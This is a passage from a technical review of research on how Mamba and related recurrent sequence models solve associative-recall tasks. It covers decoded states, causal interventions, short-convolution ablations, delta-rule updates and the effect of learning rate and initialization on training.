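$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} G_{vv}\, \xi_\tau \left( \xi_\tau^\top G_{kq}\, \xi_t \right)$$

The matrix $G_{kq}$ scores how well a stored pair matches the current pair, and $G_{vv}$ turns a stored pair into scores over the output vocabulary. Two layers with the same $G_{kq}$ and $G_{vv}$ give the same outputs on every input, even if all their weights differ.

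If the layer uses this circuit, only one block of each matrix should be nonzero. $G_{kq}$ has four blocks, because either token of a stored pair could match either token of the current pair. Its nonzero block should be the one that compares the first token of the stored pair (the key) with the current token (the query). $G_{vv}$ has two blocks, and its nonzero block should be the one for the second token of the stored pair (the value). In the designed circuit, both nonzero blocks are close to identity matrices.

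Linear Mamba layers trained on MQAR matched this pattern almost exactly for several choices of $D$ and $N$. The blocks that should have been empty were close to zero. Applying the matrices to MQAR sequences left the values at their own positions and moved the keys one position along, as expected if the convolution copies and shifts.

A linear layer with a two-token filter can link a key to its value only through the two predicted blocks, so any such layer that solves the task must have something useful in them. The empty blocks are better evidence, because a layer could have solved the task with some nonzero values there, but training removed nearly all of them.

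The two nonzero blocks were more complicated than identity matrices. Koren and colleagues attribute this to the layer learning to separate keys from values, which lets it ignore most accidental writes. The layer gives letters and digits orthogonal key vectors, so the query B never retrieves anything stored under a digit. It also gives them orthogonal value vectors, so if C is stored under B, a later query B retrieves C without raising any digit's score.

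In their version of MQAR, random tokens fill the gaps between queries. About half of the adjacent pairs there are two keys in a row, and a quarter are a value followed by a key. The layer can filter out both kinds. The remaining quarter are a key followed by a value, which look exactly like real pairs, so the layer cannot reject them. The filter also depends on the task drawing keys from one half of the vocabulary and values from the other. If any token could serve as either, fixed orthogonal directions would not separate them.

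### What the decoded state adds

When the same researchers decoded the states of trained layers into vocabulary tables, the results closely resembled the ideal table. A one-layer linear model needs no separate test of whether it uses the table, because decoding the state involves the same multiplications that the layer performs to answer a query. Each column lists the scores that the layer would produce if it received that column's key as a query.

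This makes the decoded table less independent as evidence than it looks. If the layer answers correctly, the largest entry in each key's column has to be the right value. A good table therefore shows the same thing as good accuracy, plus some detail about how strong the interference is.

The decoding reveals more about how the layer arranges the pairs. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) had proved that one Mamba layer can solve MQAR by giving every key its own slot. Decoding only the values would reveal the pairs in such a state. The trained layers needed decoding on both sides, and nearly all the numbers in their raw states were nonzero, so each pair was spread over all $N$ slots. Layers often have too few slots to give every key its own. Koren and colleagues found that one layer with $N = 32$ and $D = 64$ could perfectly solve a task with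 512 possible keys.

### Removing one component at a time

The removal experiment started from an ordinary one-layer Mamba without layer normalisation. Koren and colleagues removed one more component at each stage and trained every version from scratch with five random starts. Each sequence had 64 tokens and 16 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 128, and the layer had $D = 64$ and $N = 16$.

| Version | Accuracy |
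|---|---|
| One-layer Mamba | 100% |
| Decay also removed | 100% |
| Output gate also removed | 100% |
| Nonlinearity after the convolution also removed | 100% |
| Convolution also narrowed from four tokens to two | 100% |
| Convolution also narrowed to one token | 6% |

A convolution one token wide cannot mix a token with its neighbour, so the last version effectively has no convolution. Its accuracy of 6% is about 1 in 16, which is what a model gets by guessing among the values in the table. Guessing among all 64 possible values would be right less than 2% of the time. So the state still recorded which values had appeared, but not which key each one belonged to.

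This failure is unavoidable without decay or a convolution. Each token then adds a term to the state that depends only on that token, and the order of the terms does not affect their sum. The tables A 6 B 3 C 7 and A 3 B 7 C 6 therefore leave the layer in exactly the same state, so training could not make it answer the query B with 3 for the first table and 7 for the second.

The removals were cumulative, so the version that failed also had no decay, no output gate and no nonlinearity. Decay alone would have made the state depend on the order of the tokens, since earlier tokens would have faded more. The experiment proves that the simplified layer needs the convolution, but a complete Mamba could possibly learn to do without it. Boesch and Wee call the convolution's role in full models contested, because the comparison changes once experimenters tune the learning rate.

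The successful versions show that one layer can solve this task without decay, an output gate or a nonlinearity after the convolution. A layer that has these components may still use them, though. The unmodified Mamba could reach the same 100% accuracy by a somewhat different method.

### Is the state a hash table?

Koren and colleagues describe the trained state as a hash table. A hash table stores each value at an address computed from its key, so a lookup takes about the same time however many items the table holds. Similarly, the circuit's matrix $FE$ turns a key into a compressed code, the state update stores the value under that code, and the readout compares the query's code with what is stored. The amount of computation per lookup does not depend on the number of pairs.

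The comparison with a hash table is loose in other respects. An ordinary hash function scatters similar keys to unrelated addresses, while the Mamba layer uses a similarity-preserving hash, which gives similar keys similar codes. A hash table also usually stores the original key next to the value to detect collisions, whereas the Mamba layer spreads each item over the whole state and does not keep the original key.

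As a result, the layer cannot reliably indicate that a key is missing. In the two-dimensional example, querying with a new key D = (0.8, 0.6) that is not in the table gives scores of 0.8, 0.96 and 0.6 for 6, 3 and 7. The layer would return 3, with almost the same score as 3 gets for the real key B, whereas an ordinary hash table would indicate that D is absent.

Repeated keys also behave differently than in a hash table, where storing B = 3 and then B = 9 normally leaves 9. Koren and colleagues gave each key several values and asked for the last one. Single-layer linear models did no better than choosing at random among that key's values, so with two values they were right about half the time. Every value for a key had been written to the same place in the state, which held a roughly equal blend of them.

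Two layers solved the problem, even though the researchers kept the total state size constant by making each layer's state smaller. They propose that the first layer can read out the value currently stored under the key, and the second can then replace it by adding the difference between the new value and the old one. This mechanism is plausible and fits the improvement with depth, but accuracy alone can't confirm that the two layers divide the work this way.

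The rule for writing and reading also has older names, including Hebbian. Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026) use that name for the same update in linear attention in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*. They describe writing with non-orthogonal keys as overwriting past memories. Strictly speaking, the update only adds, so the old pair is still stored, but with interference.

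So "hash table" is a new description of a familiar associative memory. It is useful mainly because it let Koren and colleagues use existing theorems about similarity-preserving hashing to calculate how large the state has to be. Unlike an ordinary hash table, a single layer of this kind doesn't detect missing keys or overwrite old values.

### From the linear layer to full Mamba

The exact account covers only the linear layer. A full Mamba block also has nonlinearities, decay and an output gate, so there are no fixed matrices $G_{kq}$ and $G_{vv}$ to inspect.

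Koren and colleagues compared the full model's accuracy with their theory. They trained the model at many combinations of $D$ and $N$, and it succeeded and failed in much the same regions as the linear model. To fit the theoretical curve to the results, they had to halve the constant that multiplies the number of pairs, so the full model performed as though the table had about half as many pairs. The theory doesn't explain this improvement.

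Similar accuracy is weak evidence for a shared circuit, because any recurrent model with a fixed-size state will run out of room as the number of pairs grows, and a larger $D$ or $N$ will help, whatever the model does internally. The paper treats the agreement as empirical evidence and does not claim that the two models are equivalent. Its accuracy grids also show only the best of three to five training runs at each size. This is a sensible way to find out whether a solution exists, but it doesn't show how often training reaches one.

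The linear circuit's most obvious omission is forgetting. Le Corre, Huang and Bietti (2025), in *How does Mamba perform associative recall?*, probed a simplified Mamba on MQAR with a small vocabulary and, as Koren and colleagues summarise it, identified write, read and forget behaviours. A full model could well combine the circuit above with some control over what it keeps. Finding out which of its parts carry the pairs requires intervening on the full model's activations.

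## Where do interventions place the binding in trained toy models?

Arora and colleagues intervened on complete Mamba models, which include the decay, output gate and nonlinearities missing from the linear circuit. In these models too, the short convolution carries information about each key to a later token. But in nine of the ten models that learned the task, that token was the next key in the table rather than the key's own value. The researchers changed their view on whether Mamba uses induction between the first and latest versions of the paper.

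### Seven architectures on one task

The task was associative recall with a single query. Each sequence contained 32 key-value pairs, a divider token and one key to look up. Keys and values came from separate parts of an 8,192-token vocabulary. Each model trained for 16 epochs on 100,032 sequences, and only its answer to the query counted towards its error.

The main models had two blocks and a width of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. For every architecture, the researchers tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 and analysed the best model at each width. Each such experiment took about 200 training runs.

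They tested a Transformer, Mamba, H3, Hyena and three architectures that this report has not yet described. BaseConv uses filters that do not depend on the input. Based has a short convolution in its first block and linear attention in its second. DeltaNet is a variant of linear attention that corrects the value already stored under a key instead of only adding a new one.

The main score is the average probability that a model gives to the correct value. At width 256, the results were:

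| Model | Probability of the correct value | Position where restoring the second block's input brings the answer back |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | Value |
| Based | 98.5% | Value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | Query |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | Query |
| Hyena | 29.9% | Query |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | None |
| H3 | About 1% | None |

H3 scored below 3.1%, the score for guessing at random among the table's 32 values, so it had not even learned to choose among them. BaseConv scored 8.5%, and still scored 7.8% when the researchers corrupted the key, so almost none of its score came from looking up values.

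### Recall in one block or two

The Based model behaved like the Transformer, with the first block binding the pair and the second looking it up. At width 256, the corruption cut the probability of the right answer from 98.5% to 7.4%. Restoring the value reversed the drop fully, while restoring the key or the query left the probability at about 8% and 7%, respectively. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, restoring the query recovered the answer instead, so their first block had already finished the recall. The one exception among the Mamba models was the model of width 32, where restoring the key recovered the answer, which places the whole recall in the second block.

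If Mamba completes the recall in one block, a one-block Mamba should do as well as a two-block one. At width 256, the one-block model did, with 96.25% accuracy against 91.25% for the two-block model. The test set had only 320 sequences, so the gap is 16 answers. One-block versions of the Transformer and Based failed. In three-block Mamba models, the first block usually did the recall, the last sometimes did, and the middle never did.

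Arora and colleagues call this one-block pattern direct retrieval. The measurement shows only that recall was complete by the end of the first block. It doesn't establish that the model leaves the table as it is and searches it only when the query arrives, as the name suggests.

Based and Mamba could be taking the same two steps, binding with the convolution and then looking up with the recurrence. Based has these components in separate blocks and Mamba has both in one block, so an intervention between blocks would come after the first step in Based but after both steps in Mamba.

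### Retraining with a narrower convolution

Mamba models retrained with narrower convolutions assigned the right answer a probability close to zero when the filter spanned one token or there was no filter. Performance jumped when the filter spanned two tokens.

The linear layer had failed in the same way, but a complete two-block Mamba also has decay, which gives it another possible way to solve the task. If the first block's state decayed fast enough, it would hold little at each token besides that token and the one before it. This would bind each key to its value, and the second block could then do the lookup, but training did not produce this solution.

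Based also failed when the researchers replaced its short convolution with a learned filter as long as the sequence. Such a filter could put nearly all its weight on the previous token, so training probably did not find those weights. Arora and colleagues conclude that both architectures need short convolutions for this task. That holds for their training setup, but other researchers dispute whether it holds with better-chosen learning rates.

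A short convolution alone isn't enough for associative recall. Hyena also has one, three tokens wide, but it assigned the right answer a probability of only 29.9%. It may bind the pairs well enough and still fail at the lookup, because its long filters handle varying distances poorly.

The Transformer also needs help with binding, because its attention compares tokens by content. To find the previous token, it relies on position embeddings, vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence. Arora and colleagues discovered how much these matter after accidentally giving them to every architecture. At width 256, the Transformer's accuracy was 100% with position embeddings and 5.62% without. The SSMs generally did better without them.

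### What the convolution carries

The researchers also intervened on the convolution's output to separate the convolution from the recurrence. To do this, they had to run the trained weights in a slower version of the Mamba code that exposes the intermediate steps.

In the running example with a divider before the query, the sequence is A 6 B 3 C 7, the divider, then B, and the answer is 3. If an experimenter changes the first B to E, the convolution's output changes at the positions of that B, 3, C and 7, because a four-token filter mixes each token into its own position and the next three. Restoring the original output at only one of these positions tests whether the model gets its information about B from there.

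In the circuit of Koren and colleagues, that position is the value, 3. Arora and colleagues restored the convolution's output at the value and at the next key in all their Mamba models, across every width and learning rate, and averaged the results over 64 inputs. Ten of the models performed the task well enough to analyse. In nine of those, restoring the first block's convolution output at the next key, C, recovered the answer.

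In the tenth model, which had width 32 and was trained with a learning rate of 0.01, the key moved to its value, but through the second block's convolution. This is probably the same width-32 model whose second block performed the task alone in the earlier test.

Most of these models seem to write 3 under B only when C arrives. The state eventually holds the same pairs as in the linear circuit, but each pair enters one token later. The last pair in the table has no next key, but the divider follows it, so the models could write that pair when the divider arrives.

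The researchers corrupted only the key, so the experiment doesn't show how the value moves. They infer that the convolution moves both the key and the value to the next key's position. This is reasonable, since the simplest way for the recurrence to join a key to a value is to write them at the same position. Corrupting the value 3 and restoring the convolution's output at the next key, C, could test this inference.

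### Does the four-token filter explain the difference?

The width of the filter determines where a single block can bind a pair with its convolution. For the pair B 3 in the running example, the filter covers these tokens:

| Current token | Two-token filter | Three-token filter | Four-token filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the value) | **B 3** | 6 **B 3** | A 6 **B 3** |
| C (the next key) | 3 C | **B 3** C | 6 **B 3** C |
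| 7 (the next value) | C 7 | 3 C 7 | **B 3** C 7 |

A two-token filter covers both a key and its value only at the value's position. The linear layers in which Koren and colleagues found their circuit had filters of this width, so those layers could not bind the pair at the next key. Koren and colleagues also computed how strongly each query in those layers drew on each earlier position, and the result closely matched the ideal pattern, in which a query draws on the position right after its key. Their findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues because the models differed in where they could bind the pair.

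The four-token filter makes binding at the next key possible, but it also covers the pair at the value, so its width doesn't explain why trained models bind at the next key. Mamba also learned the task with a two-token filter, so the extra width isn't necessary. The two-token models still completed recall within one block, so the convolution likely binds the pair at the value.

Binding at the next key even looks slightly wasteful, because the block needs three tokens there: the key from two steps back, the value from one step back, and the current token as the query. The circuit that binds at the value uses only the previous token and the current one.

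These roles need separate channels, but they fit in the usual $2D$ if the block uses $D$ channels for values and $N$ each for keys and queries, with $N$ at most $D/2$. The arrangement has no obvious advantage. Arora and colleagues call it unusual and do not explain it.

*2Mamba2Furious* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on filter width. It builds a simplified Mamba-2 from linear attention, adding one component at a time. Adding a two-token convolution improved the model considerably, and widening it to three tokens helped only slightly more. This fits the idea that most of the benefit comes from access to the previous token. But the paper compares overall loss, which can't show where the model stores any pair.

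Repeating the intervention on Mamba models with narrower filters would be more informative. A model with a two-token filter should recover at the value. If models with three-token filters recovered at the next key, training would seem to lead to binding there whenever the filter is wide enough. If they recovered at the value, binding at the next key would have something to do with the filter's fourth token.

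### Does Mamba perform induction?

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Arora and colleagues concluded that the Transformer and Based use induction and that Mamba does not. Mamba appeared to compute the association only at the last position. In the January 2026 revision, they conclude that Mamba does perform induction, "not via the SSM, but instead via short convolutions".

The earlier measurements between blocks remain valid, and the revised paper still describes Mamba as using direct retrieval when it compares architectures at that level. It reaches its other conclusion by intervening on the convolution and using a broader definition of induction.

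*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* defines an induction head as a mechanism that attention heads learn across two layers. Mamba has no attention heads, so no experiment could find induction in it under this definition, which is the narrowest. The test between blocks is less strict because any type of layer can pass it, but it still requires the key-value pair to be stored at the value token after the first block. The revised conclusion requires only two stages, one that associates the key with its value and one that retrieves the value later.

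This broader definition has a precedent among Transformers. As Arora and colleagues point out, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had already found that a single attention layer can learn induction if it has a two-token convolution. As in a Mamba block, the convolution performs the first step and another component performs the second. It would be odd to call that model's behaviour induction but not Mamba's because Mamba uses a recurrence for the second step.

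The argument over the word "induction" is mostly about definitions, but it includes the factual question of whether the model binds the pairs before it processes the query. The first version's account, in which the model computes the association at the last position, implied that it does not. The later intervention is good evidence that it does, because in nine models the information about the key passed through a position inside the table or, for the last pair, at the divider, and the model processes these positions before the query.

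The revised wording overstates the convolution's role, though. The convolution in one block reaches three tokens back, and a pair at the start of the table lies more than sixty tokens before the query. The convolution can associate the key with its value, but the recurrence has to store the pair and retrieve the value.

### Associative Treecall

Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall (ATR) so that a value need not come directly after its key. They compare it to a sentence such as "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where a reader has to link John with chicken even though "had" separates them. Other wordings could separate them by more words.

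ATR generates its sequences with a random grammar, whose rules replace one symbol with several others until only ordinary tokens remain. Every rule produces a token at its right-hand end, and this token is the parent of everything else the rule produces. The model reads the finished sequence, a divider and one token from the sequence (the key), and must output that token's parent (the value).

For example, suppose one rule replaces S with b X c d and another replaces X with e f, producing the sequence b e f c d. The token f is the parent of e, and d is the parent of b, f and c. The parent comes one token after e and c, two tokens after f and four tokens after b, so no single offset locates the parent of every child.

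The main experiment used 20 different tokens and rules with up to five symbols on the right. Tokens can recur within a sequence, so a query always refers to the last occurrence. Some parents have many more children than others, and a model could exploit this by guessing the most common parent. To discourage that, the researchers queried the children of common parents less often.

Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. The interventions between blocks gave roughly the same results as before. The Transformer, Based and BaseConv mostly recovered at the value, while Mamba recovered at the key or the query.

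The researchers then removed Mamba's convolution. This had reduced performance on ordinary associative recall to almost nothing, but on ATR the model of width 256 still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. The answer now came back mainly when the researchers restored the value, which means that the first block had joined the child to its parent and the second block did the lookup, as in a Transformer. Without the convolution, the first block's state must have carried the child forward to its parent.

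This result shows that a Mamba without a convolution can learn a two-block solution, so the architecture does not rule one out. Something about ordinary recall, or about training on it, prevented the model from learning one on that task.

### How much the task explains

One explanation is that adjacent pairs favour the convolution and scattered pairs favour the recurrence. The experiments don't isolate this cause, because ATR differs from the recall task in other ways. Its vocabulary has 20 tokens instead of 8,192, so the model has far fewer token vectors to learn and distinguish. Its models also trained for 32 epochs instead of 16.

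The grammar also inflates scores by making some answers predictable without recall from context, since certain parents appear with certain children more often than chance. BaseConv scored 8.5% on ordinary recall but 89.7% on ATR. A one-block Transformer, which cannot perform induction, still answered 74.69% of the queries correctly. The 93.4% score is therefore less impressive than it would be on the original task.

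Arora and colleagues checked for memorisation by training new models on 80% of the possible query-answer combinations and testing them on the rest. At width 256, the Transformer scored 95.62% on combinations from training and 68.12% on new ones. Mamba also got some new combinations right but generalised less well than the Transformer, and H3 beat Mamba at three of the five widths. So performance came partly from memory of the grammar and partly from a more general ability.

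The interventions are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure how much the answer changes when the key in the sequence changes. For most architectures, they identified the same positions on familiar and new combinations. The two-block pattern in Mamba without a convolution is therefore better evidence than that model's score.

The standard Mamba's behaviour on ATR is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, all architectures learn the same mechanism on both tasks. The measurements between blocks look similar, but those measurements could not distinguish direct retrieval from a convolution followed by a lookup.

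In the sequence b e f c d, a four-token filter at d covers only e, f, c and d, so it cannot join b to d. If a single block answers that query from context, it must bind b and d differently from the adjacent pairs in ordinary recall. Alternatively, it may use the convolution for close pairs and rely on the grammar it learned in training for distant ones. Intervening on the convolution's output and separating the results by the distance between child and parent could distinguish these possibilities.

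A simpler experiment could test the effect of adjacency by keeping the original recall task, with its 8,192-token vocabulary and arbitrary pairs, but putting a varying number of filler tokens between each key and its value. If Mamba then learned the two-block solution without its convolution, adjacency would be the likely reason that it failed before. If it still failed, vocabulary size or training difficulty would be a better explanation.

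## Is the convolution necessary, or does it only make recall easier to learn?

A Mamba without its convolution may fail at recall because no setting of its weights solves the task, or because such weights exist but training did not find them. Much of the disagreement about the convolution comes from experiments that can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a model could do without a convolution

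A recurrence that takes only the current token as input stores each token under its own key, so another component, such as a short convolution, has to pair neighbouring tokens. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that, given these pairs, one layer of linear attention solves MQAR with no parameters except the token embeddings.

An earlier layer could provide the previous token instead. Take a channel with two slots that receive the same input and have decay factors of 0.1 and 0.01. Let the readout subtract the second slot from the first and divide by 0.09. The weight on the token $\ell$ steps back is then

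$$\frac{0.1^\ell - 0.01^\ell}{0.09}$$

The weight is 0 for the current token, 1 for the previous one, 0.11 for the one before that and about 0.01 for the token three positions back. The output is therefore mostly the previous token, with small contributions from earlier ones that faster decay would reduce. Since each block adds its output to its input, the next block receives the current and previous tokens at the same position and can bind them. A two-block Mamba can therefore represent at least an approximate solution without convolution.

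Training may still have trouble finding it. Mamba's slots start at $A = -1, -2$ and so on, which gives these two decay factors when the step size $\Delta$ is about 2.3. But $\Delta$ starts between 0.001 and 0.1, so training would have to raise it at least 23-fold in some channels, and this would do little to lower the loss until the second block has learned to use the result.

With a single block, whether the convolution is necessary depends on the decay. Koren and colleagues' layer without decay or a convolution provably could not solve the task, because its state did not depend on the order of the tokens. That proof no longer applies if the decay depends on the token. When 3 follows B, it rescales what B has just written, which leaves a trace of 3 in the state. Every later token rescales that trace again, so it isn't obvious how a layer could recover many pairs this way. Mamba can hold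 more detailed traces than Mamba-2 because its slots decay at different rates, so a later token can change the pattern of an old write across the slots. In Mamba-2, one decay value shrinks the whole head equally.

### The delta rule

Some recurrent models use a different update called the delta rule. The layer first reads out the value that the state currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

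$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(x_t - h_{t-1}B_t)\,B_t^\top$$

Here $\beta_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. If $\beta_t = 1$ and $B_t$ has length 1, reading the state with $B_t$ immediately after the write returns exactly $x_t$.

The earlier example of interference stored 5 under (1, 0) and 7 under (0.6, 0.8), which gave a state of (9.2, 5.6). With the delta rule, the state after the first write is (5, 0), and reading it with (0.6, 0.8) returns 3. The layer therefore writes only the difference between 7 and 3, which is 4, and the state becomes (7.4, 3.2). The second key now returns 7. The first returns 7.4, an error of 2.4, compared with 4.2 under the additive update. When a key repeats, the new value replaces the old one instead of being added to it.

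The update can also be written as

$$h_t = h_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t B_t B_t^\top) + \beta_t x_t B_t^\top$$

The matrix in brackets is the transition, which determines what happens to the old state. It differs from the identity matrix only in the direction of $B_t$, so papers call it a rank-1 transition. Mamba's transition is diagonal, so it can shrink individual slots but can't mix them.

This mixing may help a model that has no convolution. When the layer reads 3 after B, it subtracts whatever the state returns for 3's key vector. If the key vectors of B and 3 overlap, the subtracted content includes part of what the layer just wrote for B, so the state then contains a product of B's content and 3's key vector. This is a cruder way to join neighbours than a convolution, because the same thing happens for any two tokens whose key vectors overlap.

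### Switching one component at a time

Boesch and Wee measured what the convolution, the transition and the decay each contribute. They trained one-layer models of width 32, with a state of 1,024 numbers, to recall 32 pairs. Guessing among the values in the table scores 6.8% on this task. The four-token convolution added about 500 parameters to a model of about 29,000 and did not enlarge the state.

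| Component added | Model | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Delta rule with decay | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Convolution | Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |
| Rank-1 correction, no convolution | RWKV-7 | 39.0% | 65.3% |
| Rank-1 correction, with convolution | RWKV-7 | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Decay, no convolution | Delta rule | 56.1% | 51.8% |

RWKV-7 is a recurrent architecture with a separate decay for each slot and a correction much like the delta rule's. Boesch and Wee could switch off this correction, leaving a diagonal transition, without changing the number of parameters.

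The convolution made the biggest difference in every model, raising even the diagonal version of RWKV-7 from 39.0% to 95.8%. The rank-1 correction helped considerably without the convolution but added only about three points with it. This may be because the correction does some of what the convolution does, although a model at 95.8% also has little room to improve.

The results do not show that rank-1 transitions are better in general. In a rerun that trained each model ten times, an ordinary Mamba-2 with its convolution scored 84.9%, while RWKV-7 with the correction but no convolution scored 70.2%. Such comparisons had made diagonal models look stronger or weaker depending on which model had the convolution.

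Over twenty training runs, the difference in scores between the models with and without decay was within the noise. An earlier comparison, based on three runs, had suggested that decay lowered scores by 32 points. In the twenty runs, scores ranged from 9% to 93% without decay and from 30% to 80% with it. The paper's closing discussion still lists decay as a disadvantage, but the twenty-run comparison doesn't support this.

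Decay may instead slow learning. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained linear-attention models with the same state size for much longer, 128 passes over 100,000 sequences. Models with decay learned MQAR more slowly but gradually approached the performance of those without it. Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained larger one-layer models to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention got 91.4% of the tokens right, compared with 83.7% for a version with one decay value per head and 66.8% for a version with a separate decay value per channel. Both versions with decay could have matched plain linear attention by setting every decay factor to 1. But many channels in the per-channel version never learned to keep their contents, so after training it performed worse than its architecture allows.

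Boesch and Wee's scores also depend on how limited the memory is. With 8 pairs, every model scored 100% except Mamba-2 without its convolution, which scored 58%. Boesch and Wee report that every model solved every setting at width 128.

Their Mamba-2 figures need some caution because they come from their own version of the model, written to run on ordinary graphics cards. It trained less well than the official code, which scored 86.7% with the same state size. The 15.1% score without the convolution also comes from their version, so some of that failure may be due to the implementation.

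### Tuning the learning rate

Boesch and Wee trained all the models in the table with the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They then tried three rates, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, for the models without a convolution. At 0.003, the delta-rule model reached 87.0% without the convolution, up from 51.8% at the original rate, and 99.9% with it. The gain from the convolution therefore shrank from 47 points to 13. A higher rate might shrink it further, because 0.003 was the highest they tried without the convolution. Mamba-2 without its convolution never got above 17.2%.

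Okpekpe and Orvieto had already shown that Mamba's performance on MQAR depends heavily on the learning rate. Over more than 3,000 training runs, Mamba scored close to zero at most learning rates and close to 100% in a narrow range, while transformers did well over a wide range. The grid of rates in the original MQAR study was coarse enough to miss Mamba's range, so researchers who reused that grid could wrongly conclude that Mamba can't do the task.

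They then removed components from one-layer models:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on queries only | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without the convolution | 98% |

The attention results fit the mechanism described earlier. A convolution on the keys adds information about the preceding B to the key at 3's position, so the query B can match it. A convolution on the queries doesn't link the items in each stored pair. Okpekpe and Orvieto also report 99% with a convolution on the values only, which is harder to explain because a convolution that looks backwards can't bring 3 to B's earlier position.

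Mamba's 98% without the convolution is the most important result in this dispute because it shows that at least one version of Mamba can learn multi-query recall in a single layer without one. However, the study covered widths from 64 to 2,048 and between 4 and 64 pairs, and the results table doesn't give the width or number of pairs, so it is hard to say how demanding the test was.

They found that a similarly narrow range of learning rates worked on the copying task, where the model's depth and width also mattered. A Mamba with 12 layers and 80 million parameters scored 0%. Doubling the depth, which brought the model to 150 million parameters, raised the score to 16%, while widening it to the same size raised the score to 100%. A researcher who added layers to match a Transformer's size would have wrongly concluded that Mamba can't copy.

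DeltaNet was the only recurrent model the researchers tested that trained about as reliably as a Transformer. They suspect that decay makes Mamba harder to train. The gradient from an answer is multiplied by every decay factor between the query and the key-value pair, so it can shrink to almost nothing.

### Where the studies conflict

| Study | Model without a convolution | Width | Pairs | Result |
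|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | One linear layer, no decay | 64 | 16 | 6% |
| Arora and colleagues | Two-block Mamba | 16 to 256 | 32 | Close to zero |
| Boesch and Wee | One-layer Mamba-2, tuned | 32 | 32 | 17.2% |
| Boesch and Wee | One-layer delta rule, tuned | 32 | 32 | 87.0% |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto | One-layer Mamba, tuned | 64 to 2,048 | 4 to 64 | 98% |

Koren and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the others, because their layer had no decay either and could not have solved the task with any weights.

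Arora and colleagues concluded that the convolution is needed, while Okpekpe and Orvieto found that it isn't, although both trained complete Mamba models on a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The most likely reason is the amount of training. Arora and colleagues used 16 passes over about 100,000 sequences with one graded answer each, or about 1.6 million graded answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto used 50 passes over 100,000 sequences, which would give between 20 and 320 million graded answers if they queried every pair once. They also followed the recurrence with a small feed-forward network, which could help to decode pairs that the state stores in an awkward form.

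The two studies disagree less than the gap between 17.2% and 98% suggests. Boesch and Wee tested Mamba-2, which has only one decay value per head and so has fewer ways than Mamba to make up for a missing convolution. In their experiment, the diagonal version of RWKV-7, which has a decay for each slot, scored 39.0% without the convolution, compared with 15.1% for Mamba-2. Their models were also narrower than any of Okpekpe and Orvieto's. If their statement that every model succeeded at width 128 includes Mamba-2 without its convolution, the two studies agree about wide models.

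The task format may also matter. In ordinary MQAR, the model answers at the position of the query key. Boesch and Wee instead put a masked token after each key and have the model fill it in. A one-layer model's input at that position is only the mask, so the model must also carry the query key forward one step. A convolution does this easily, so it may help in their format in a way that it doesn't in ordinary MQAR.

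To measure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the architecture, one could train Mamba and Mamba-2 without convolutions, at several widths and on both formats, using the same fine grid of learning rates.

Language models can also do without the standard convolution. Lahoti and colleagues trained a Mamba-3 model of about 440 million parameters on text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it. Perplexity rose to 16.68 when they also removed the learned offsets and modified update that replace the convolution.

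Mamba-3's replacement for the convolution doesn't bind neighbouring tokens in the same way. Separate convolutions on $x$ and $B$ let the layer write $x_t B_{t-1}^\top$, which stores the current token under the previous one. Mamba-3 adds $x_{t-1}B_{t-1}^\top$ to $x_t B_t^\top$, but both terms join a token to itself. A deep model can bind neighbours across layers, but a single Mamba-3 layer has no direct substitute for the convolution's role in MQAR. Overall perplexity doesn't measure how well the model recalls.

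### Starting closer to attention

Training can also fail because of the weights it starts from. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) changes only these initial weights and keeps the architecture the same. The researchers had noticed that Mamba models that failed to copy mostly used recent input, while a single attention layer placed in the same model attended all the way back to the original string.

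Their method makes each Mamba layer start out close to linear attention. It has up to four parts:

- Set $A$ close to zero, so that the decay factors start near 1 and the state keeps what it reads.
- Set the step size $\Delta$ close to 1, so that all channels write with similar strength.
- Make the weights that compute $B$ and $C$ similar, so that a query starts out matching keys that resemble it.
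- Start the convolution as a filter that passes on the current token and ignores the others.

In 24-layer models, the change to $A$ made the most difference for Mamba. Mamba-2 benefited from the changes to $A$, to $B$ and $C$, and to the convolution, and did best with all of them. The convolution change slightly harmed Mamba. The team suggests that this is because Mamba, unlike Mamba-2, has further linear projections after the convolution.

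A two-layer Mamba-2 of width 1,024 struggled to copy strings of 1,000 tokens with the usual starting weights, but could fit strings of about 4,000 with the new ones. On MQAR, the limit rose from sequences of about 900 tokens to 1,800 or more. On copying, a model with $N = 32$ and the new starting weights did about as well as one with $N = 512$ and the usual weights, so the default models were using only a small part of their memory.

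All these models kept their convolutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether Mamba needs one. It does show that the starting weights can cause a failure that looks like a lack of memory. A useful next step would be to repeat the test on a Mamba without a convolution, starting some first-layer channels at a large $\Delta$ so that they already approximate a one-step shift.

### Four pairs among distractors

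Boesch and Wee's distractor task shows that a model can fail completely even when its architecture isn't what limits it. Models that could hold 32 pairs without filler fell to chance on four pairs with filler. All 45 runs, which covered three types of recurrent model and sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, scored between 1.4% and 2.3%. Random guessing would score 1.9%.

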